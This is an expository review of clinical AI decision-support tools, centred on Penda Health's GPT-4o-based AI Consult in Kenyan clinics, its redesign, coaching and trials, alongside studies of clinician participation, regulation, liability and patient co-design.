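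Members of the public were much easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read an explanation. A hospital could therefore harm patients by showing them the same explanation it shows their doctors, even if both groups had asked for it.

The results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answer easier to verify. A radiologist can compare a step in the AI's reasoning with the scan. A doctor in Zurich cannot check at the bedside whether a white cell count should account for 0.05 of a risk score, but can quickly look up whether an earlier high score came before a real complication. If this is right, the Zurich doctors asked for the more useful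 display.

Their unit could test this with its old records, which already show which of the 143 patients developed the complication. Doctors could judge a sample of these cases with the score alone, with Shapley values or with the clinical history they asked for. The sample should include plenty of cases in which the score was wrong, because when the score is right, any display that leads doctors to agree with it will seem to help.

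## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: redesign, uptake and patient outcomes

Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried out AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model from OpenAI to check a clinician's notes while the patient is still there. Researchers measured both clinicians' errors and patients' health, whereas the studies of explanations mostly recorded what clinicians wanted to see on a screen. Doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial found no clear effect on patients' health.

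### A button that confident clinicians did not press

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. At one clinic, staff may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

Before it used AI, Penda added decision trees to its health record in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, with the help of other efforts to improve quality, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees only helped with conditions that somebody had written rules for, while a language model could comment on almost any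 case.

The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, was a button in the health record. Clinicians pressed it, chose the kind of advice they wanted and got a written answer. They soon complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a one-paragraph summary. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that these summaries made up 61% of all requests over the following eight months. In the same period, use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Clinicians rated about a third of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up.

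Clinicians praised the advice much more often than they acted on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of them.

The panel also found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of these (58%), the advice appeared at least partly in the final notes, which suggests that clinicians followed it. By comparison, the tool reduced only 22% of the risks that were already in their notes. Part of this gap may come from how the panel counted. In most of the cases rated as major concerns, the tool had failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" such advice without changing anything, but they had to change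 their plans to follow good advice.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 answers and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were also harmful by the team's standard, finding none in 100 would be extremely unlikely. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards, though the panel also looked only at the longest type of answer.

### How the second version decides to interrupt

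Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians who felt confident about a case did not ask for help, even when it might have been useful. Relying on clinicians to press a button for help has this basic weakness because they cannot tell which of their confident diagnoses are wrong. In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit automatically.

When the clinical officer fills in part of the record, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and then clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of problems that call for each of three colours. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

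Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then leave the notes as they are or change them, and any change triggers another check.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

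The tools at Duke used a number as the threshold for an alert, whereas Penda sets the threshold in words and examples, such as an instruction that missing vital signs should always produce a red alert. A clinician can read and dispute an instruction like that without knowing statistics. But nobody can calculate beforehand how many alerts a new instruction will cause, so Penda had to try each wording.

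The table lists the main changes and what prompted them.

| What Penda noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Confident clinicians did not press the button | Checks run automatically in every visit |
| In tests, advice came as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | Checks run as the clinician leaves each part of the record |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Acknowledgements no longer start a check |
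| Red alerts demanded a fuller medical history than clinicians could realistically write | A more lenient standard for the history |
| Moderate problems could appear only as a pop-up or not at all | The yellow bell |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | The green tick |
| Alerts asked for children's blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure, and for tests its clinics lack | New instructions to the model |
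| Answers slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Faster code, with an average wait of under three seconds |

The last two problems came up after the launch, through surveys, online discussions and visits to every clinic to watch clinicians work. Earlier tests had not revealed the slowness. Too many irrelevant alerts would have led to alert fatigue, as happened with Duke's first sepsis pop-ups.

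Korom and colleagues are partly right to describe this process as co-design with frontline clinicians. Clinical officers clearly influenced when and how the tool interrupts them, but Penda's quality team wrote the specification, and the published accounts do not show the officers deciding that the tool should look for their errors. Most of the changes suited everybody, since managers don't benefit from alerts that clinicians ignore. The interests of managers and officers did conflict over the history alerts, and Penda conceded to the officers. Fuller histories would have been good for quality, but the officers would have had to write them.

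### Coaching, ranking and the "left in red" rate

On January 30, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. This let Penda compare what officers did with and without the alerts.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on at least one part of the notes was still red. During the first month the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were having very little effect. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them mostly good and concluded that the officers needed more encouragement to act on them.

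Penda then began "active deployment". Each clinic had a peer champion, a high-performing colleague who showed others how to use the tool. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Some officers were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write during the visit instead. Penda also sent officers their personal left-in-red rates and their rank among colleagues, and recognised those who did well.

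By the end of the study in April, the rate had fallen to 20% among officers who saw the alerts but was still about 40% among those who did not. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that officers had learned to avoid some mistakes without being warned, although they may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts. The officers who ignored the most alerts improved little and got worse again towards the end.

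Emergency doctors at Duke had disliked the idea that others could see when they overrode a tool. Penda went further and ranked its officers on their overrides. Korom and colleagues say many officers were surprised by their position, but mention no objections to the ranking. Still, the ranking rewards agreement with a tool that is sometimes wrong. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An officer who cared about the ranking might have withheld a justified injection.

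### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied this rollout across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. To find errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment each from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results during active deployment.

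| | Reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These are relative reductions. The absolute rates can be calculated from the last column. The doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% and 29%.

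The doctors often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors scored only 0.23 on whether there was a diagnostic error and 0.22 on whether there was a treatment error. But since they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements would be more likely to hide a difference between clinicians with and without it than to create one.

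A bigger problem is that the doctors judged the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult asks for fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who told a mother when to bring her child back, but did not write it down, could get a lower rating than one who did both. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, but probably not all of it, because the doctors also found fewer wrong medicines.

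Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the other worked for Nairobi County. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. But the authors published their code and some results unfavorable to the tool.

The researchers credit active deployment for much of the effect, because treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, a drop that could be due to chance. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls the deployment work "strikingly effective". But Penda was also improving the tool's speed and instructions during that month, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of those improvements.

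The study found no clear benefit to patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Safety reports recorded one death in each group. The software had produced red alerts in both cases, but in one the officer was in the shadow group, and in the other, early in the rollout, the alerts were not yet reliably visible. Penda's reviewers thought acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

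### The 2026 trial: no clear difference for patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues used patients' health as the main outcome. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51).

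The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

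The treatment failure rate was higher with the tool (2.2%, or 102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (2.0%, or 94 of 4,654). But after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. In the invented example below, patients treated with the tool do better at each of two clinics but worse overall, because most of them are at the clinic with more failures.

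| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The adjusted figure is probably fairer, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. That is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the group with the tool had slightly more failures.

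### What rare outcomes hide

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a larger effect than most tools have. If AI Consult prevented 16% of failures, in line with its effect on diagnostic errors, 94 failures would become about 79. Chance alone often moves a count of that size up or down by about ten, and the uncertainty is greater here because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. A study would need more than 80,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for this similarity.

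Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, with 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on such events would take over 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. Penda has enough patients for a trial of that size, with about 400,000 visits a year, but the researchers decided against extending the trial because of the work and expense of getting each patient's consent and following up by phone.

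Harm, like benefit, is hard to detect when outcomes are rare. The paper's summary describes the tool as safe, but its discussion states that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms and did not show that care with the tool was as safe as care without it.

The result may also be weak because many patients in primary care have illnesses that pass without much treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 study supports this. Its doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone were feeling better, so most of those errors can't have made much difference within eight days.

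Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke years later. But the trial also measured some of the clinical decisions themselves and found no improvement in those either. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% without it, and gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

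The officers may not have used the advice enough. The trial added no incentives to follow it, although the 2025 study had described incentives as important. The six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The physicians judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases.

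The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version in 2024, and the two groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. Any such learning would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

### Which result counts

The verdict on AI Consult depends on the objective.

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Better notes and plans | In the trial, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 74% higher with the tool, and of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
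| Clinicians' approval | In 2025, all 36 officers who answered a survey said it improved care, and three quarters said it did so substantially |
| Patients' satisfaction | Identical in both groups in the trial |
| Shorter visits | About three and a half minutes longer with the tool in 2025, but 11 minutes in both groups in the trial |
| Lower cost | 4 cents a patient for the model, and 15 cents less spent on antibiotics |
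| Patients' health | No clear difference in either study |

A quality manager could reasonably keep the tool because of the first row. A clinical officer who works without senior colleagues might want it because of the second. However, only 63% of clinicians with the tool answered the survey, and the others may have liked it less. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and still likes having the tool.

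The tool seems to save 11 cents a patient, or about $44,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, not counting the cost of the engineers and the coaching. The saving on antibiotics comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, and it may reflect cheaper drugs, since prescribing rates hardly changed. A health ministry that wants to reduce deaths would have much less reason to buy the tool, at least until a larger study shows a benefit.

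Some of these objectives can conflict. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients apparently like to get a prescription. A clinic that judged AI Consult by patient loyalty might want fewer warnings about unnecessary antibiotics.

Mateen described the trial's findings as "reassuring but also sobering". He and his colleagues conclude that any short-term benefit is probably modest, but think that better notes and plans may eventually improve health. That is a fair reading, although the long-term benefit still needs evidence. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.

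Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had been sceptical before the trial came out. Okumu (2026), in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, warned of "premature celebration" after the 2025 study made headlines. The trial largely bears this out, because the news of fewer errors had spread before anyone knew whether patients did better. He later told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continued oversight. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved either, praised the trial for going beyond simulated cases. He sees more promise in using AI to help clinicians see more patients, which is a different objective again and one the trial did not measure. (The Gates Foundation also supports the NPR team that produced the story.)

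Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, and Penda can switch to one fairly easily because AI Consult relies on written instructions to a general model. A better model would probably give bad advice less often, and officers might then trust it more. But the physicians in the trial already accepted 92% of the red-alert advice they reviewed, and a new model would not make treatment failure more common or easier to study. It would also have to be fast, which is partly why Penda chose GPT-4o. Slower models that reason for longer could give their advice after the officer had told the patient what to do.

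## What studies of many projects show

Penda owned the clinics, employed the clinicians and wrote the model's instructions, so it could change AI Consult within weeks. Most clinical AI involves more separate groups. Researchers who interviewed people across several hospitals and research groups heard many of the same complaints as in the individual projects. But they mostly chose people they could easily reach, so their interviews show that the same problems occur in different places but can't be used to estimate what share of projects has them.

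### Different hopes for the same tool

In peripheral arterial disease, narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply, usually to the legs, and some patients eventually need an amputation. Duke built a model to find patients with the disease who had not been diagnosed or were not being fully treated. Each week, a team led by a vascular surgeon discussed some of the patients the model had flagged and sent advice to their primary care doctors, much as in Duke's kidney programme. For *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease*, Wang, Hogg and colleagues (2023) interviewed all 12 people directly involved in the first four weeks and asked them what would count as success.

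| Group | Interviewees | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 2 | Fewer preventable complications, and a tool that other hospitals could use for research |
| Operational | 5 | Lower costs, better health for patients, and primary care doctors who consider the team's advice |
| Technical | 5 | Little downtime, an efficient process, and data that clinicians can use |

These hopes differ, but a single tool could satisfy all of them. The disagreement is much milder than the one over Duke's heart attack alert, perhaps because the team read the charts itself and asked little of the primary care doctors. Those doctors were also the most likely to object, and only one of them was among the 12. Kellogg, Sendak and Balu co-wrote this study too, so it doesn't independently support their account of Duke's other tools.

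Choosing which patients to help was harder. The model flagged more than 1,000 people a week, and the team could discuss about 20 of them in its weekly hour. The team needed to show results to secure funding, so it favoured patients who were about to see their primary care doctor. This made it more likely that somebody would act on the advice, but it meant passing over people who seldom see a doctor. The model also lacked the records of about a fifth of patients, whose doctors used other software. One interviewee who worked in operations said these patients were more often older, poorer and non-white. Duke's leaders had wanted the tool to make care fairer, but the team's need to show results worked against that aim.

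In Europe, people's goals for a project depended partly on who had started it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, who took part through CAIDX, an EU-funded project on AI for diagnosis. Clinicians who had started a project emphasised medical quality, safety and workload, while efficiency and costs became more prominent when managers had started it.

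Both groups wanted to save time, but for different purposes. Clinicians hoped to spend more time with each patient. One researcher would have pitched AI to a hospital's commercial director partly by estimating how many more patients the hospital could treat. The same hour can't go to both longer conversations and extra appointments, so "efficiency" is a poor objective to agree on until someone has said how the saved time will be used.

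Hospitals also tried to protect clinicians' time by leaving them out of the early stages. This backfired when the finished products lacked basic things clinicians needed. One company's director complained that the doctors who came to meetings were department heads or researchers, who had the time, and that he also wanted to hear from people working in the emergency room. Developers can therefore truthfully report that they involved doctors even if no end users took part.

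The CAIDX findings rest on less evidence than a reader might assume from the number 55. The formal analysis used 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, and one researcher coded them. Partners in the other countries then compared the results with notes from their own interviews. This is a reasonable check on whether the German complaints sounded familiar, but people may be more likely to recognise a problem on a list than to raise it themselves.

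Doubts about workload also came up in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England* (2026), for which researchers asked 18 people about a tool that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. Participants thought the tool could be valuable but questioned whether clinicians would be willing and able to fit it into their work.

### Sharing knowledge between professions

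People working on medical AI can clash even when their interests don't conflict. For *We'll have to see how it works*, Henkin, Remfry and colleagues interviewed 13 members of three British research groups in early 2023. The groups, each with 20 to 30 researchers, were using AI to study patients with several long-term illnesses. Their work was at an early stage, so no ward had to use a tool yet. They still struggled to work together, mainly because each profession had its own idea of what counted as a finished piece of work.

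A data scientist might try 15 slightly different ways of grouping patients and want to show them all. One study participant explained that a computer scientist can see trying many interesting things as a conclusion in itself, whereas a clinician wants to know which version to use. A statistician in the same study was used to choosing the method in advance and producing one set of results. An epidemiologist was dismayed that AI researchers often gave no measure of uncertainty, which medical researchers consider essential.

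Privacy rules made these differences harder to resolve. Much of the data was kept in secure computer systems that only approved people could enter. To discuss it with anyone else, researchers had to prepare summaries or even made-up patient records. In one secure system, about 50 projects shared two of the specialised processors that deep learning needs. When a clinician suggested a change, the group might not see the result until a later meeting.

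The conversations were still useful. Clinicians could say that a pattern in a model never occurs in practice, or that an apparent exception is common. Patients asked about quality of life, which the records did not measure, and at least one researcher went looking for something in the data that could stand in for it. (The interviewees included staff who organise patients' involvement, but no patients.)

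Better explanations and more time together could reduce this kind of friction. They would have helped much less at Duke, where emergency doctors understood the heart attack alert well enough but did not want to do unpaid work for another department. If a project team treats every objection as a misunderstanding, it will explain the tool again when it should change who does the work. Some of the confusion that Henkin and colleagues found may have faded since 2023, as more clinicians have used AI themselves.

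### Who takes part, and in which decisions

For *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published between 2012 and February 2026 in which clinical staff helped to develop or test AI tools. They screened 4,318 records and kept 37. Their review shows what participation usually consists of, but not how common it is, because they left out projects without clinicians.

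Only eight of the 37 studies used terms such as co-design or participatory design. Many of the rest relied on interviews, focus groups or prototype tests, and some amounted to consultation. The review lists doctors in at least 27 studies, nurses in 16 and therapists in five, partly because most of the tools were for doctors. But nurses record much of the data that such tools use, and they notice changes in patients that may never be entered in a structured field in the record. Rambach and colleagues argue that a tool built without nurses can reproduce those gaps in the record.

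Clinicians influenced the interface far more often than the model. In 21 studies they helped to develop displays or explanations, and in six they helped to identify variables for training the model. Developers mostly chose the model and algorithm themselves. An earlier review by Schwartz and colleagues and a study of 80 participatory AI projects by Delgado and colleagues found a similar division of labour.

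Some of this division makes sense, since an emergency nurse has no particular reason to prefer a random forest to a neural network. But the label and the threshold are technical settings too, and a team that leaves "the model" to its developers may hand over those choices without noticing.

Most studies described participation in only one or two phases, usually design or evaluation. By then, somebody has normally decided what the tool is for. Sixteen studies reported that lack of time or organisational limits had restricted participation, while only five mentioned paying participants or giving them time off from other duties. Unpaid participation will favour senior doctors and researchers who control their own schedules, as the company director in the CAIDX study had noticed.

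A few teams dealt directly with differences in power. One held separate sessions for doctors and nurses, so that the nurses could speak without their seniors in the room. Most publications did not cover these differences, but they often described participation in general only briefly, so some teams may have done more than they reported.

Many of the 37 studies reported benefits, such as more relevant requirements and screens that were easier to use. These benefits are plausible, but the people who reported them had usually run the project. Teams whose workshops achieved nothing would also have less reason to publish.

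### What the guidance asks for

Published guidance gives little practical help to developers who want to involve clinicians. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 sets of recommendations for building, testing, reporting or appraising data-driven decision support tools. Nine made no recommendation about involving clinicians. Most of the others treated clinicians as users who need training and a clear display. A minority also treated them as experts who could improve the tool.

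None of the 32 recommended involving clinicians in preparing the data or in monitoring a tool after approval, although nine covered data preparation and three covered monitoring. Several of the earlier cases suggest this is a mistake. At the British teaching hospital, a clinician helped explain why a model for a rare lung disease was suspiciously accurate. At Duke, staff suggested some of the most useful changes to Sepsis Watch after its launch.

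Formal checklists for reporting research are especially influential because leading journals publish them and researchers may treat them as instructions for doing the research. None of these checklists presents clinicians as experts, so a team could follow one fully and publish in a good journal without asking clinicians what the data meant.

Evans and colleagues searched for guidance up to September 2024 and left out specialty-specific documents. The EURAID framework, which gives clinical experts and users formal roles, came later. More detailed guidance might not change much by itself, since a team can report on a checklist that it consulted nurses without acting on their answers.

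### Low use after joint design in the Netherlands

Participation does not guarantee adoption. A Dutch project called Gezonde zorg, Gezonde regio ("Healthy care, healthy region") had trouble even though it made joint design a founding principle. It brought together general practitioners (GPs), an insurer, software companies and others to build alerts for GPs about patients at risk. GPs, practice nurses and patients helped to decide which clinical problems mattered most, developers said what was technically possible, and funders judged what was affordable.

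The partners also settled several likely conflicts early. The insurer and the GPs did not want software companies to make large profits from their data and effort, so the companies agreed to charge their costs plus a small margin, and nobody would own the finished tools. GPs could trace the steps behind any recommendation and override it.

*Interorganizational Mechanisms for Developing and Implementing Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Santema, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the tools as sets of rules and others as based on data. The AI among them used logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient to estimate a probability. This counts as machine learning only in a broad sense and is much easier to inspect than the network in Sepsis Watch, so what happened next cannot be attributed to an opaque model.

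GPs barely used the first alerts, which arrived as PDFs and required a separate login to another system. The partners then recruited the region's largest supplier of GP record software and built the alerts into the record. GPs still used them less than the partners had expected.

From 2018, the project worked harder to get the tools used. It produced training and webinars, sent staff to the practices, and set up a committee of GPs, assistants, developers and the insurer to find out what was going wrong. The insurer and the software companies had invested heavily and wanted a guarantee, so the partners agreed on minimum rates of use, and the organisations had to act if a rate fell below its minimum. An account manager at the insurer said, "It's no longer optional to use the algorithms." The insurer also paid GPs for using them.

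By 2022, seven tools were running in 160 practices with about 550,000 patients. Santema and colleagues consider this a success, but they give no figures for how often GPs acted on the alerts, or for use before and after 2018. They chose the project because it had succeeded, and interviewed 15 people involved in it. Two of the researchers had advised the project.

The case is evidence that participation alone is not enough to secure adoption, because the project still needed integration, training, payment and pressure after the joint design. It is weaker evidence about whether participation helps at all. The project deliberately worked with practices that liked to experiment, so most of the GPs who later received the alerts had probably played no part in designing them. A GP who likes to experiment can represent colleagues' clinical needs quite well but have more patience with new software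 than they do.

Minimum rates of use also change what the usage figures mean. Heavy use of an alert suggests that GPs find it worthwhile if they are free to ignore it, but may only show that they are complying if someone follows up on low use. Penda's ranking of clinical officers had a similar drawback.

One part of the Dutch method seems easy to copy. The project tried the first version of each tool in one or two practices, then in five to ten, and only then in all of them. A GP who found a fault in the first round could get it fixed before it reached half a million patients.

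### Changing a tool after approval

Repeated rounds of feedback are hard to reconcile with the regulation of medical devices. A regulator approves a particular version of a tool based on tests of that version, and the results may no longer apply if the tool changes. The problem is greatest for adaptive tools, which keep learning from their users. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, cite earlier work reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve fully adaptive tools.

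Manufacturers can still make some changes without a new application each time. A US law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan must describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. If an outside body has certified a device, European device law separately requires approval for changes that could affect its safety or performance.

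Suppose nurses who use an approved sepsis alert ask for a higher threshold, a model that takes account of their own worry about a patient, and permission not to phone the doctor about patients already on antibiotics. A plan could cover the threshold, because the manufacturer can test a range of values in advance. The second change would be much harder to cover unless somebody had foreseen it, because it needs new data and a retrained model. The third may not require a change to the software. Duke made this kind of change when it dropped some of the required Sepsis Watch calls.

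Planning ahead therefore favours changes that developers can imagine before the launch, but users often discover what they need only afterwards. Manufacturers could reduce the problem by asking clinicians which settings they might want to adjust before writing the plan. The restriction also protects patients. A change that saves nurses 20 calls a day may cause the system to miss a few more cases of sepsis, and the nurses on one ward would probably see too few cases to notice.

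Hospitals still need to check a tool after it has been approved. Goerss and colleagues argue that certification suits AI poorly, so users have to do part of the quality control, and that many doctors do not realise this. One radiologist told them that he had no time to check his software and assumed that somebody responsible had done so. This was understandable, since a doctor can't test every program he uses. The hospital could do the testing, but only if it has given somebody the job. Stricter certification might not help, because small companies already find the process too complex and expensive.

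### Fear of being sued

Fear of liability can stop doctors from giving feedback on an AI tool. Mansi and colleagues showed 19 American doctors a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it. The doctors wanted to report its errors, partly to protect other doctors' patients, but feared that doing so could count against them in court.

Their concern came from the health record software they already used. For some drugs with serious risks, it shows a safety warning that the doctor has to click to confirm having read, and the click becomes part of the medical record. The doctors did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would also be recorded. If it was, a lawyer might ask why a doctor had rejected the advice, or why the doctor had followed it when it was wrong.

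They worried about giving feedback for the same reason. One doctor wanted to suggest improvements to the tool's advice for patients with several illnesses, but did not know what would happen if a patient later came to harm and sued. Another would only give feedback copied from the medical notes. Developers would learn from this what the doctor had decided, but seldom what was wrong with the recommendation.

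The study records what doctors feared and doesn't examine how courts have ruled. The tool was imaginary, and doctors might worry less about a real one that their hospital had adopted with clear rules. Still, uncertainty could be enough to keep them silent. The most cautious doctors may be the ones who stay silent, which would leave developers hearing mainly from people who are comfortable with the tool.

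A hospital could collect feedback outside the patient's record and tell doctors in advance who can read it. Whether this protects the doctors would depend on what a court can order the hospital to hand over, so the hospital's lawyers would need to be involved before the developers add a comment box.

### Why a fair comparison is hard to run

Neither the studies above nor the four-phase account from Westchester compare tools built with clinicians to tools built without them. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities*, a 2022 review, comes closer. It covers 17 studies of decision support for people in long-term care, 11 of which tested the tool's effectiveness. Users or other interested people had been involved in developing nine of those 11 tools. Of the nine, two had clearly positive results, four had mixed results and three had no significant effect. The reviewers found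 no clear link between involvement and effectiveness, but the other two tools were too few for the comparison to be likely to reveal one.

A proper trial would have to randomly assign whole projects to be built with or without clinicians. Suppose 40% of tools built without clinicians are still in use after a year, and 60% of those built with them. Reliably detecting a difference this large would take about 95 projects in each group, or 190 in all. At Duke's rate of 15 tools in five years, developing that many would take more than 60 years. If each project took the 8,000 hours that Sepsis Watch did, the trial would use about 1.5 million hours of staff time.

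Simply comparing existing projects is cheaper but misleading. Hospitals that involve clinicians may also have more money, better data and more interested staff, any of which could explain their success. A team may also invite clinicians only after a project runs into trouble, which would make participation look less effective than it is.

It would be hard even to define "without clinicians", because every model of disease depends on diagnoses that clinicians made, and most developers consult a doctor about something. An ethics committee might also reasonably refuse to let a team developing a risky tool ignore the people who will use it.

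Researchers could instead test one part of participation at a time. A hospital might prepare two versions of one model's alert, one designed by the developers alone and one revised with ward staff, and randomly assign each ward to one of them. It could then compare how often staff acted on correct and incorrect alerts, how much time they spent and what happened to the patients. The main difficulty would be that nurses and doctors move between wards and carry habits from one version to the other. Such a trial would be affordable, but it would test clinicians' influence over a finished model, the kind they already have most often. It could not show what would have happened if clinicians had chosen a different problem for the model to address.

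## Patients as designers, and clinicians who build models with coding agents

In most of the projects so far, somebody had chosen the problem before the participants joined. But at a workshop reported in 2026, 11 people with heart failure changed a tool's purpose. Another 2026 study tested whether clinicians could build models without a human developer by instructing a coding agent (an AI program that writes software, runs it and fixes its errors).

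### Eleven patients redesign a discharge tool

People with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly, often go to an emergency department when they become short of breath. A doctor has to decide whether they can safely go home. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in a European project that is developing a risk prediction tool for such decisions.

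The patients prepared with an online course and a webinar on AI. They then met over two days for five hands-on sessions based on FUTURE-AI, a set of principles for trustworthy medical AI. They were used to commenting on things that others had made, but did much more than comment once they felt free to design. In the last task, two groups separately designed their ideal tool and came up with nearly the same one.

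The first column of the table lists what both groups wanted. The second is an estimate of the burden it would place on other people, which the study did not measure.

| What the patients wanted | What developers or clinicians would give up |
|---|---|
| A tool for patients, not just doctors | Doctors' control over who sees a prediction and when |
| Information about the whole person, not just emergency tests | The convenience of using data the hospital already records |
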